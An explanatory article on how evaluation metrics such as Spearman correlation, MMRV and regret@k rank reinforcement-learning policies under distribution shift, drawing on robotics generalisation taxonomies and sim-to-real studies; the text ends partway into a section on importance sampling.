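# Ranking reinforcement-learning policies under shift: unseen environments, changed observations and transfer between domains

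## What does it mean for a metric to rank policies correctly?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards how to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated robot or a patient under treatment. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes their interaction as a loop. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a new observation (such as a camera image or a set of joint angles), and the agent updates its internal state and acts again. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. Training adjusts this rule. Once training stops, the policy is fixed, and a developer can copy, store and test it.

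The reward is a number that scores an action in a given situation. Many tasks break naturally into separate runs, called episodes; Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, give plays of a game and trips through a maze as examples. The return is the total reward that a policy collects in one episode. Since chance affects most episodes, developers compare policies by their average return:

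J(π) = E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over episodes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the sum of the rewards. In many robot tasks the reward is 0 until the last step, then 1 for success or 0 for failure, so the average return is the success rate.

### A cheap score for an expensive question

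A training project usually produces several policies, because developers try different settings and save copies as training proceeds. They then have to choose among them. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained 256 policies for each task by varying the algorithm, network size, learning rate and training length. To measure how good the policies were, they ran each one for 100 episodes, or 25,600 episodes per task.

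Running every policy to measure its true performance is practical in a simulator but mostly impractical on a physical robot. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, compared 452 simulated grasping policies from one training set and 391 from another, but their real-robot comparison covered 15 models, with success rates measured over 714 episodes. Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, say that a rigorous comparison of robot policies still takes thousands of physical trials. Testing can also be unsafe in medicine. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied policies for treating sepsis, where trying several untested treatments on real patients to see which works best could be dangerous.

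The target setting is the environment in which the policy must finally perform, and results there count as the truth. Developers can use it only sparingly, so they compare policies by an evaluation metric, which is any score used for that purpose, whether it comes from logged data, a simulator or a benchmark. There is nearly always some shift, meaning a difference between the target setting and the setting that produced the policy or its score. A developer who relies on the metric assumes that the policies would rank in the same order in the target setting.

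If a developer plans to deploy whichever policy scores highest, a metric only needs to put the policies in the right order. Adding 0.2 to every score, or halving every score, leads to the same choice. Irpan and colleagues note that model selection in general only requires predicting some statistic that correlates with return, not the return itself. The usual test of a metric was the mean squared error between estimated and true return. That error would have meant little for their own scores, which use logged data to rate policies by a method called off-policy classification and do not estimate return directly. So they trained a large set of policies, measured the true return of each, and reported how well the scores correlated with it.

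Paine and colleagues make the same distinction between estimating a policy's value and picking a good policy from a set. They also include absolute error among their measures, because zero error would imply a perfect ranking. But a metric's estimates can be far off for every policy and still put the policies in the right order.

A metric can be correlated with performance in the target setting without ranking policies in the same order. If the correlation is below 1, there may be a rank reversal, meaning that the metric and the target setting order a pair of policies differently. Even a correct ranking doesn't establish whether any of the policies should be deployed. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty*, note that practitioners also use value estimates to decide whether a policy is safe and worthwhile to deploy. That decision depends on the values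 themselves, since the top-ranked of four treatment policies can still be a bad one.

### Rate changes and rank changes

When conditions shift, the average drop in success rate is a poor guide to whether the ranking of policies has changed. A shift can cause a rate change, in which all the policies score lower but keep their order, or a rank change, in which at least one pair trades places. Suppose four invented policies, P, Q, R and S, have success rates of 0.80, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10. If a change of lighting halves all four rates, the average falls from 0.51 to 0.26. Most people would call that a serious failure to generalise, but P is still the best policy, so a developer who had already picked it chose correctly. If the new lighting instead harms only Q, lowering its rate from 0.75 to 0.35, the average falls only to 0.41, but R now ranks above Q.

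*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) reports both kinds of change in a comparison of five vision-language-action policies, which control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. For one task in one simulator, the experimenters replaced the banana the robot had to pick up with corn, a zucchini, a hotdog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn, and briefly retrained the policies on each object. The success rates changed, but the order of the five policies stayed the same for every object.

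On the real robot, the ranking of the five policies depended on what the experimenters changed. GR00T N1.7 came first when they changed the look of the scene and fourth when they reworded the instructions. These rankings are based on five trials for each combination of policy, task and type of change, so some of the difference may be noise. The banana experiment covers a single task, so it only weakly supports the paper's general conclusion that mismatched objects affect a ranking less than the simulator's fidelity does.

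### Four ways to measure agreement

Suppose there are N policies, and policy i has metric score Mᵢ and target performance Tᵢ. The oldest measure of agreement between the two lists is the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)(Tᵢ − T̄) / √( Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)² · Σ(Tᵢ − T̄)² ),

where M̄ and T̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. A high value means that a gain of a given size in the metric goes with a roughly predictable gain in the target. Irpan and colleagues report a close relative, R², which for a straight-line fit is the square of r. Squaring removes the sign, so a metric that orders policies backwards can still have a high R². It needs a companion that shows direction.

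Their companion is the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks in place of scores. If dᵢ is the difference between policy i's rank under the metric and its rank in the target setting, and no two policies tie, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N(N² − 1)).

A rank correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. It depends only on order, so the shape of the relationship and the distance between one policy and the next don't matter.

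Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, found both Pearson and Spearman correlation inadequate for their purpose. They were building simulated copies of robot workspaces and wanted changes that help in simulation to help on the real robot too. They did not aim to reproduce real success rates exactly. Pearson correlation can penalise a simulator that ranks policies correctly if simulated and real success rates are not linearly related. It is also unstable when policies perform about equally in the real world, because small differences, often just trial noise, can then change r a lot. Spearman correlation doesn't require a linear relationship, but it is still sensitive to small differences. It penalises swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping a good policy with a poor one, if each pair is adjacent in the ranking.

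Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies, define a violation:

V(i, j) = |Tᵢ − Tⱼ| if the metric and the target disagree on whether i scores lower than j, and 0 otherwise.

Then take the largest violation that involves each policy and average over the policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

An MMRV of zero is perfect. The metric is in units of target performance, so a value of 0.10 means that the worst misranking involving a policy spans, on average, ten percentage points of real success. The two correlations are the same whichever list is treated as the truth. MMRV can differ because it measures gaps only in target performance, so its users must first decide which procedure counts as the truth. *AutoEval* (2025), which describes a system for automated testing on real robots, treats real-world tests run by people as the gold standard and evaluates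 a simulator, an offline error score and its own procedure as substitutes for them.

The last measure looks only at the consequence of a choice. Regret@k is the target performance lost by testing the metric's top k policies and keeping the best of them:

regret@k = (highest T among all N policies) − (highest T among the metric's top k).

Paine and colleagues define it as how far the best of k policies would fall short of the best of all, if we could run those k in the actual environment and measure them reliably. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) normalises this shortfall by dividing it by the gap between the truly best and truly worst policies. The result runs from 0 to 1 whatever the scale of the rewards, so tasks with different scoring systems can be compared.

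### One set of policies, three metrics

The invented policies P, Q, R and S show how much these measures can differ. Their target success rates are again 0.80, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10. Metric 1 swaps P and Q, Metric 2 swaps Q and R, and Metric 3 ranks all four correctly but on a badly distorted scale.

| | Target | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
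| Q | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| S | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Spearman | | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pearson | | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| MMRV | | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0 |
| Regret@1 | | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Metrics 1 and 2 each move two policies by one place, so Σdᵢ² = 2 and the Spearman correlation is ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 for both. Their MMRVs, however, differ by a factor of seven. Metric 1 reverses only P and Q, whose true rates differ by 0.05, so its MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.025. Metric 2 reverses only Q and R, whose true rates differ by 0.35, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0)/4 = 0.175.

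Regret@1 instead rates metric 2 above metric 1. A developer who follows metric 1 deploys Q and loses 0.05. One who follows metric 2 deploys P and loses nothing, because metric 2's large mistake affects only policies further down the list, which the developer would not deploy. Pearson correlation, like MMRV, rates metric 1 above metric 2, but it rates metric 3 about as low as metric 2, even though metric 3 puts all the policies in the correct order.

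The choice of measure therefore depends on the decision. Regret@1 suits a single choice among exactly these candidates, because its value can change when one is removed. If P turns out to be too slow for the robot's onboard computer, the developer must choose among Q, R and S. Metric 2 then selects R, with a regret of 0.35, while metric 1 selects Q, with zero regret. MMRV suits a developer who will use the metric repeatedly to compare new pairs of designs, which is the use Li and colleagues had in mind. Spearman correlation suits cases where the whole order matters and the margins are unimportant or unknown. Pearson correlation suits predicting how much a policy will improve, since it is the only one of the four that tests whether differences in score track differences in performance.

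Yang and colleagues list several scores for the top of a ranking, and these also disagree. Top-k precision is the share of the best k policies that appear anywhere in the metric's top k, and top-k accuracy is the share that appear at their correct rank. For k = 2, metric 1 has a precision of 1 and an accuracy of 0, because it puts the best two policies in its top two but in the wrong order. Metric 2 has 0.5 on each.

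Yang and colleagues call scores of this kind ordinal, and regret cardinal, because regret measures how much performance is lost. They add that the true ranking need not be based on average return; in safety-critical work, the variability of the return may matter more. They propose estimating a probability distribution for each policy's value, then choosing the ranking that does best in expectation on whichever score the user cares about. In their experiments, this beat both ranking by average estimates and the more cautious method of ranking by the lower end of a confidence interval, which did not always lead to lower regret.

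Measured data show the same divergence as the invented example. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.7 and an MMRV of 0.102 for one simulator under visual changes. For another simulator, tested with unfamiliar objects, the figures are 0.5 and 0.035. The first simulator reverses two pairs of policies out of ten and the second reverses three, so the first has the better order by a simple count. Its mistakes, though, involve policies that lie much further apart on the real robot, and its MMRV is nearly three times as high. Someone who picked a simulator by Spearman correlation alone would take the one with the costlier errors. (The two figures come from different real-world tests, so the comparison illustrates the measures better than it ranks the simulators.)

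### When only the best policy will be used

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) criticizes Spearman correlation by comparing two rankings of ten policies. The first reverses the top five policies and orders the bottom five correctly, which gives a correlation of 0.76. The second places the best two correctly and reverses the other eight, which gives −0.02. Yet a developer who follows the second ranking deploys the best policy immediately, while one who follows the first has to test five policies to find it.

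This happens because the formula counts every dᵢ equally, wherever it occurs in the list, so eight misplaced policies that nobody will ever deploy outweigh the two that matter. Spearman correlation is still useful. If a metric orders the bottom eight backwards, something is wrong with it, and that is a reason to hesitate before trusting its top two places on the next set of policies. But the coefficient is a misleading description of how well this particular choice went.

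Kurenkov and Kolesnikov recommend plotting regret@k for every k, where k is the number of policies a developer can run in the target environment, which they call the online evaluation budget. The budget can change which algorithm looks better. For a simulated hopping robot, they computed the expected best return from testing a random sample of an algorithm's trained policies. With one policy tested, behavioural cloning, which simply imitates the logged actions, scores slightly higher than the more elaborate conservative Q-learning (1,794 against 1,773). With all 30 of its policies tested, conservative Q-learning reaches 2,832, while behavioural cloning, which had only three policies to test, reaches 2,179. The ranking of methods for selecting policies also changed with the budget in their experiments, and when the budget was small, picking policies at random was sometimes as good as any of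 those methods. Reporting regret@k for a single k, without a random baseline, can therefore make a metric look better than it is.

Regret@k assumes that running k policies in the target setting is acceptable. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov concede that focusing on the best result makes their approach less useful where a bad trial does serious harm. A hospital may have to set k to 1, but a larger k can still apply to an intermediate step. Using only historical records, Tang and Wiens cut a long list of candidate policies to a short one with a fast, rough estimator, then use a slower, more accurate estimator to pick the best policy from it. The first estimator only has to keep a good policy on the short list, and regret@k measures this when k is the length of that list.

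### Ties at the floor and the ceiling

If a test is so hard that every policy scores near 0 (a floor effect), or so easy that every policy scores near 1 (a ceiling effect), the scores differ so little that they give almost no information about the policies' order. Each measure then fails in a different way.

Suppose first that P, Q, R and S all score 0, the metric's floor, while their target rates are still 0.80, 0.75, 0.40 and 0.10. Both correlations are undefined because the scores do not vary, which makes the denominator zero. If only some policies are tied, each of them is usually given the average of the ranks they share. The short formula for ρ then no longer holds, and ρ has to be computed as the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

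MMRV still returns a number because it checks whether the metric and the target agree on whether policy i scores strictly lower than policy j. When the metric ties two policies, neither scores strictly lower on the metric, but the worse one does on the target. The tie therefore counts as a violation only for the worse policy. In the example, the viol, or largest violation, is 0 for P, 0.05 for Q, 0.40 for R and 0.70 for S, which gives an MMRV of 0.2875. This equals the average regret from choosing one of the four policies uniformly at random, which seems a reasonable penalty for a metric that cannot distinguish them. A complete reversal of the order would give an MMRV of 0.6125.

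When several policies tie for the top score, regret@1 depends on how the developer breaks the tie. Suppose policies P, Q and R all score 1.00, the metric's maximum, and S scores 0.60. The regret is then 0, 0.05 or 0.40, depending on which of the three tied policies comes first in the file. A published regret figure from such a test may reflect the sorting routine as much as the metric.

A ranking error is harder to notice when the policies' target results are close together. No violation can exceed the gap between the best and worst policies, so if the true success rates run from 0.00 to 0.02, MMRV cannot rise above 0.02, even for a metric that orders the policies exactly backwards. Plain regret@1 has the same bound, but normalised regret@1 for that metric would be 1, the worst possible value. Both regret values are accurate, because the metric ranks the worst policy first and choosing that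 policy lowers the success rate by two percentage points. They only make sense together with the spread of the true results.

The 15 real-robot models that Irpan and colleagues compared had success rates from 17% to 91%, so they differed enough to be ranked meaningfully. Ranawaka and colleagues report both a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and a mean MMRV of 0.018, across seven tasks and five types of policy. The MMRV could have been low because the policies all performed alike, but the high correlation makes that less likely.

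When policies tie, a developer can make the test harder or easier until the scores spread out, but this adds another difference between the test and the target.

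## In what ways can the test differ from training?

A robot trained in daylight may have to work at dusk, lift heavier boxes than it practised on, or follow an instruction in unfamiliar words. Researchers classify such shifts by the cause of the failure, the part of the environment that changes, or what the policy has to do differently. The same shift can fall under a different heading in each scheme.

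### Why a policy fails

Irpan and colleagues wanted their scores to hold up under the generalisation failures that reinforcement learning often runs into. They listed three, which they called "a few common" scenarios and did not present as a complete taxonomy:

- **Insufficient off-policy training data.** Off-policy data comes from some other policy, such as an older controller. If there is too little of it and the agent gathers no new experience of its own, the agent may memorise the situations and actions in the log.
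- **Mismatched off-policy training data.** The log may be large, but a systematic bias in how people or machines collected it leaves out parts of the target setting.
- **A gap between the training and test domains.** The inputs differ, the dynamics differ, or both do. Their example is the difference between simulation and reality.

Their grasping experiments contained a version of each: 100,000 logged episodes, 900,000 episodes without the test objects, and simulated training for a real robot.

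With too little data, a policy can fail even when the test environment is identical to the training environment. These causes can also act together. If an object is missing from the log, the data is biased, but the object also looks different and may slip differently in the gripper, which creates a small domain gap too. Distinguishing the causes is still useful because their remedies differ. More data of the same kind helps when there is too little of it, but does little to correct a bias, which calls for data collected in another way.

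Irpan and colleagues argue that off-policy evaluation can in principle detect all three failures, provided the scoring data come from the final test environment. This condition is demanding because someone must already have run some policy there.

*The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) distinguishes more sharply between gaps in the data and changes in the environment. It defines a state as reachable if some sequence of actions in the training environments has a non-zero chance of leading to it. No action leads from a reachable state to an unreachable one, so if every test episode starts in a reachable state, everything that happens in the test could also have happened in training. A policy that acts optimally in all reachable states will then be optimal in the test as well, and any failure comes from what the agent explored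 and learned.

Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents in a small grid of four rooms, using 40 starting states. They varied how long the agents kept making some random moves, from the first 50,000 steps to all 500,000. The return in training hardly changed. With more exploration, the return rose from new but reachable starting states, and also in rooms with a new layout of doorways, which the agents could never have reached in training. Training return was therefore close to useless for choosing between these agents, although some were clearly better prepared for the test.

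### Which part of the environment changes

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe shifts through the environment instead of the data. "Zero-shot" means that the policy gets no training in the test environments and no data from them. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is, a reward and a distribution of starting states. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context c, which fixes one particular version of the environment:

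- c ~ p(c): chance picks a context at the start of the episode, and it stays the same until the end.
- s₀ ~ p(s | c): the starting state depends on the context.
- o = φ(s, c): so does what the agent observes in a given state.
- s′ ~ T(s, a, c): so does the next state after an action.
- r = R(s, a, c): so does the reward.

Only the set of available actions is the same in every context. In Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is the level number. In the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks, the context is a list of numbers that set the colours and camera angle. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the patient is the context in medicine, because patients respond differently to treatment and have different measurements.

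The developer trains on one set of contexts, C_train, and wants the highest average return on another, C_test. The difference between a policy's average returns on the two sets is its generalisation gap. A ranking made in training is correct if ordering the policies by average return gives the same result on C_train as on C_test.

The definition gives four types of variation. The starting state varies if a cup stands on the left in one episode and on the right in another. The observations vary if the camera moves or the table changes colour. The dynamics vary if the floor becomes slippery, and the reward varies if the robot has to fill the cup instead of washing it.

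Kirk and colleagues counted these types in 55 environments that researchers could use to test generalisation. The starting state varied in 42 of them (76%), the observations in 29 (53%), the reward in 20 (36%) and the dynamics in 19 (35%). Of the 55, 34 combined several types. Ten varied only the observations, nine only the starting state, one only the dynamics and none only the reward. Kirk and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to the work involved. Recolouring a scene or rearranging its objects is easier than building a physics engine with adjustable parameters, and a designer who changes the reward must also find a way to convey the new goal to the policy. Developers therefore had fewer ready-made tests for changes in friction or motor delay than for changes in colour.

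The count weights each environment equally, however many people used it, and the field has changed since. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 papers and found that the field had split into one part dominated by large language models and another concerned with generalisation within specific domains. The four types still apply to language-model agents if "dynamics" includes how a website or software tool responds to a command.

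Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects to the assumption that the context stays fixed for a whole episode. For example, a robot may move from a paved footpath onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. Biedenkapp also separates allogenic contexts, which the environment imposes (gravity, terrain), from autogenic contexts, which depend on the agent's own behaviour (battery charge, wear). The distinction matters when comparing policies, because two robots may start with equally full batteries, but the one that moves wastefully will finish its run on a weak battery, and so under different dynamics. Resetting the battery before every short trial would hide that weakness.

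### How far the test lies from training

The size of a shift matters as well as its type. Suppose a robot trains with varying floor friction and light brightness, where 1 is the normal value of each. In half of the training episodes, friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 and brightness stays at 1. In the other half, brightness ranges from 0.5 to 1 and friction stays at 1, so the robot never trains on a slippery floor in dim light. (This example adapts one that Kirk and colleagues give for friction and gravity.)

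| Test | Friction | Brightness | Distance from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1 | Interpolation |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | Extrapolation on one factor |
| D | 0.2 | 1.5 | Extrapolation on both factors |

Test A lies within the training conditions, even if the robot never trained at a friction of exactly 0.7. Test B combines two values that the robot encountered only separately in training. Tests C and D use values outside the training range.

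Kirk and colleagues also define combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as the region outside the training set but inside its convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains the set. The two definitions can conflict. Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). Test B is inside it, but a test with friction 0.5 and brightness 0.5 is outside, although both values appear in training. Kirk and colleagues count the matching point in their example as combinatorial interpolation, so they seem to mean familiar values in a new combination.

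A test value can lie between or beyond the training values only if the factor has an order, as friction and the number of objects on a table do but colour scheme does not. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered factor to be the easiest, followed by new combinations that involve an unordered factor, extrapolation along an ordered factor, and finally extrapolation to an unordered value that the policy has never met. Levels generated from a random number don't fit on this scale, because nobody can tell whether the features of level 4,000 fall inside or outside the range covered by levels 1 to 200.

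*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) still uses the scheme. Its experiments vary only the dynamics and use separate sets of contexts for training, interpolation and extrapolation.

A test that differs greatly from training may be too hard to rank policies. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) compares a robot policy trained by imitation with a version improved by reinforcement learning. Both did well in familiar scenes. With the positions of objects swapped, both scored 0% on all five tasks. This result shows the limits of both policies but doesn't rank them.

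### What a robot policy must cope with

A label such as "dynamics" describes the environment and leaves open whether the policy has to act differently. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from the policy instead. They had in mind vision-language-action policies. A task, in their terms, has a distribution of starting states, an instruction l and a rule for what counts as success. A perturbation turns a base task into a new one, and they classify it by three tests:

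- It is **visual** if the distribution of first camera images changes: p(o₀) ≠ p′(o₀).
- It is **semantic** if the instruction changes: l ≠ l′.
- It is **behavioural** if an expert policy, meaning one that succeeds at the task, would change its distribution of actions.

A perturbation can pass more than one test, so there are seven possible categories. Within these, Gao and colleagues list 22 finer axes, such as camera viewpoint, rephrased language and object position. Most of the changes below come from their running example, the task "put carrot on plate". The middle column uses the four types of variation from Kirk and colleagues' survey.

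| Change | What varies in the environment | What the policy must cope with |
|---|---|---|
| The plate has another colour | Observation | Visual |
| The instruction becomes "put the orange object on the plate" | Observation (the instruction is part of the input) | Semantic |
| The carrot is much heavier but looks the same | Dynamics | Behavioural |
| The carrot lies somewhere else | Starting state | Visual and behavioural |
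| The instruction becomes "put carrot in sink" | Reward, with a new instruction to show it | Semantic and behavioural |
| The robot must move a zucchini instead | Observation, dynamics and reward | Visual, semantic and behavioural |

The columns don't match one to one. If the carrot weighs two grams more, the dynamics have changed, but an expert would move the same way, so the change belongs to none of the seven categories. A change of starting state, the most common variation in Kirk and colleagues' count, usually combines two kinds of difficulty, because the robot has to see that the carrot has moved and then reach for a different place. A benchmark that mixes the two cannot show which one made a policy fail.

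Gao and colleagues limit the scheme to single changes and short tasks. They argue that the seven categories are complete for policies of this type because the categories cover every combination of images, language and actions, but they note that a robot with touch or hearing would need more. The 22 axes have a weaker basis because they come from problems reported in earlier papers, and Gao and colleagues expect others to add to them.

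### One real robot under every heading

Each scheme covers sim-to-real transfer, in which a policy trained in simulation controls a physical robot. Irpan and colleagues treat it as a domain gap, with differences in both the camera images and the dynamics. Kirk and colleagues treat it as a single contextual Markov decision process in which some contexts are simulated and others are real. The context affects the dynamics, the observations and the starting states, but probably not the reward, because lifting a cup, for example, counts as a success in both simulation and reality.

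Sim-to-real transfer is normally a visual perturbation under the definitions of Gao and colleagues. It is also behavioural if real friction or slow motors require different movements, and semantic only if the instruction changes too. Luo and colleagues more simply separate the environment (its states, actions and dynamics) from the task (the reward, starting states and episode length). Under their division, sim-to-real transfer changes the environment but not the task.

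Whether a policy trained in simulation must interpolate or extrapolate on a real robot depends on the simulator. In domain randomisation, developers train the policy in many versions of the simulated environment, varying factors such as lighting and friction, and hope that real conditions will fall within the training range, or at least near it. This can only work for the factors the developers vary.

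Moving to a real robot also changes many things at once, which single-change tests may not capture. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) studied this in a simulator with six vision-language-action policies. It changed the camera position, lighting, the robot's starting pose, image quality, motor response and instruction wording, first one at a time and then all together. At each of three severity levels, it ran 400 starting configurations through all seven conditions, with the same settings in the single and combined tests.

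A policy's success rates under single changes are not enough to predict its success rate when the changes are combined. If two changes each leave a policy with a success rate of 75%, they may cause failures in the same quarter of the configurations or in two different quarters, so the share of configurations in which the policy succeeds under each change separately can be anywhere from 50% to 75%. Combining the changes can also have effects of its own. Sawada and Kasahara call it an emergent failure when a policy succeeds under each of six changes alone but fails under all six together, and a compensated success when it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all six together.

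In the most affected case, 34.5% of the configurations changed outcome in one of these two ways. The two effects move the average in opposite directions, so they can cancel out. Even where the overall difference was too small to detect statistically, up to 29.0% of configurations had changed outcome. For the policy VLA-JEPA, 75% of the failures under the mildest combined change came from configurations in which it had passed all six single tests.

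Some of this may be chance, because several of the policies act with some randomness. Sawada and Kasahara reran those policies and found similar rates, but that doesn't show that the same configurations changed outcome both times. Anyone who ranks policies by their average over single-change tests assumes that combined changes affect all the policies alike. That assumption is risky, because the balance between emergent failures and compensated successes differed from policy to policy.

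### Can one policy be best in every version?

If the context changes and the policy's observations don't reveal the change, it may be impossible for the policy to perform well in every context. Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, therefore proposed that a benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in every training, validation and test version of the environment. This condition holds automatically in image recognition, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is mirrored or its brightness is changed. Similarly, new background textures in a video game don't change the best move.

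The test can change physics that the policy does not directly observe. In many simulated robot tasks, the policy observes only joint positions and velocities. A single snapshot of these does not reveal gravity, which affects acceleration. If strong and weak gravity require different actions, no policy that reacts only to the current snapshot can be optimal in both.

Biedenkapp gives a minimal example in which the context c and the action a are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A policy that cannot see c has to guess. Suppose that c is 1 in 60% of training episodes but in only 40% of test episodes. A policy that always chooses 0 averages a reward of 0.6 in training and 0.4 in the test, while one that always chooses 1 averages 0.4 in training and 0.6 in the test. The ranking reverses only because the mix of contexts changes, and neither policy generalises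 better.

If the policy can see c, it can always choose the opposite value and earn 1. The first remedy Irpan and Song discuss is therefore to add the context to the observation, which they call conceptually simple but impractical. The other is to give the policy a memory, so that it can infer the context from what has happened so far. Policies for Atari games usually receive the last four frames for this reason, and Irpan and Song cite a robot policy that had encoded the hidden physics in its memory after training under randomised dynamics. Memory is often the more realistic option for sim-to-real transfer. A simulator can supply the exact friction, but Kirk and colleagues point out that this value won't be available on the real robot.

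The principle also helps interpret the taxonomy of Gao and colleagues. Only two of their 22 axes are purely behavioural, namely hidden changes to an object and hidden changes to the scene, such as a different mass or friction. By definition, the first image and the instruction give no sign of these changes. A policy that acts on a single image can pass such a test only by luck, so a low score may reflect its inputs more than how well it learned.

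Policies can change rank between training and test even if the same policy is optimal in both, because developers compare imperfect policies. In the earlier invented example, Q fell below R because the new lighting harmed only Q, and this could have happened even if the best movements stayed the same.

A benchmark that breaks the principle is not always a bad one. If a doctor cannot know in advance how a patient will react to a drug, for example, the best treatment policy is the one with the best average result. Irpan and Song accept that a policy that is robust on average may be sufficient in practice. But the test then needs roughly the same mix of contexts as the target setting, because the mix can affect how the policies rank.

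### Is a single measure of generalisation possible?

Kirk and colleagues think one general score is unlikely to work for so many kinds of shift. They draw an analogy with Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no optimisation method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. Improving a policy under one kind of shift might make it worse under another, in which case a single score could not measure progress on both. Kirk and colleagues recommend separate benchmarks for specific problems, such as visual distractions or sparse rewards.

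The analogy alone doesn't settle much, because the theorem covers every conceivable problem, including absurd ones, whereas real tasks have a lot in common. For example, objects fall, and a cup is still a cup in another colour. Experiments are needed to find out whether results under one shift predict results under another.

Gao and colleagues calculated how robot policies' performance on one axis correlated with their performance on others. The average Pearson correlation between axes in different categories was 0.02. Within categories, it was 0.84 for visual axes, 0.87 for combined semantic and behavioural ones, 0.36 for combined visual and behavioural ones, and −0.07 for semantic ones. They suspect that semantic axes have little in common because recognising an object by its properties takes a different kind of reasoning from understanding a rephrased sentence. These figures agree with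 Kirk and colleagues' view, but they are weak evidence because the main comparison covered only three policies, with five trials per condition. With so few policies, a correlation can easily be strongly positive or negative by chance.

Wang, Ung and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPlayground*, applied the same definitions to six policies on simulated block-stacking and placement tasks. The six included π0.5 and Adapter, which adds trainable tokens to a vision-language model. When the blocks had a new colour, both succeeded in 46% of trials. When the instruction changed so that the robot had to place a yellow block to the left, π0.5 succeeded in 76% and Adapter in 4%. The standard errors were at most seven percentage points, far too small to explain that gap. Results also differed between changes in the same category. Under another visual change, a green patch as the target, π0.5 succeeded in 80%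 of trials and Adapter in 38%. On two of the tasks that required new behaviour, no policy exceeded 2%, so those tasks could not rank the policies.

Results on physical robots are similar. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action policies on 100 demonstrations per task and ranked them on several types of robot. GR00T N1.7 came first on a low-cost arm, and π0.5 came first on a research-grade arm and on a two-armed robot. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). This is no better than chance, because unrelated rankings average 1/4 for four robots and 1/3 for three.

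Each robot had its own set of tasks, so the disagreement may come from the tasks as much as from the robots. But Nguyen and colleagues also ranked the policies without any training on the specific task. On all three robots where they could compare the two, those rankings poorly predicted the order after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations.

Relying on a single measure is less of a problem when one policy is far ahead. In a separate experiment on a two-armed robot, Gao and colleagues compared three policies on seven axes, and Gemini Robotics On-Device consistently outperformed the other two. A developer choosing the best of the three would have picked it on almost any axis. When policies are as close as π0.5 and Adapter were on the recoloured blocks, their order depends on which shift is tested, so the developer has to know which shift to expect in the target setting.

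## Can a score computed from logged data rank policies in a new setting?

If an older policy has already run in the target setting, its records may be enough to rank new ones. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected by other policies to estimate how good a new policy is without running it. A hospital could compare treatment policies using the records of past patients, and a robotics team could compare grasping policies using last month's grasps. But the log contains only the outcomes of actions the older policy took, so it lacks the outcomes of any different actions a new policy would have taken.

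### Why the standard methods did not suit camera-based robots

Importance sampling deals with this mismatch by reweighting the log. Episodes that the new policy would often produce count for more, and episodes that it would rarely produce count for less. The weight of an episode is

w = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ),

where π is the new policy, π_b is the policy that collected the data, and the product runs over all steps. Suppose π_b goes left half of the time and π goes left 90% of the time. A ten-step episode that always goes left gets a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, while one that always goes right gets about 0.0000001. A handful of episodes then determines the whole estimate.

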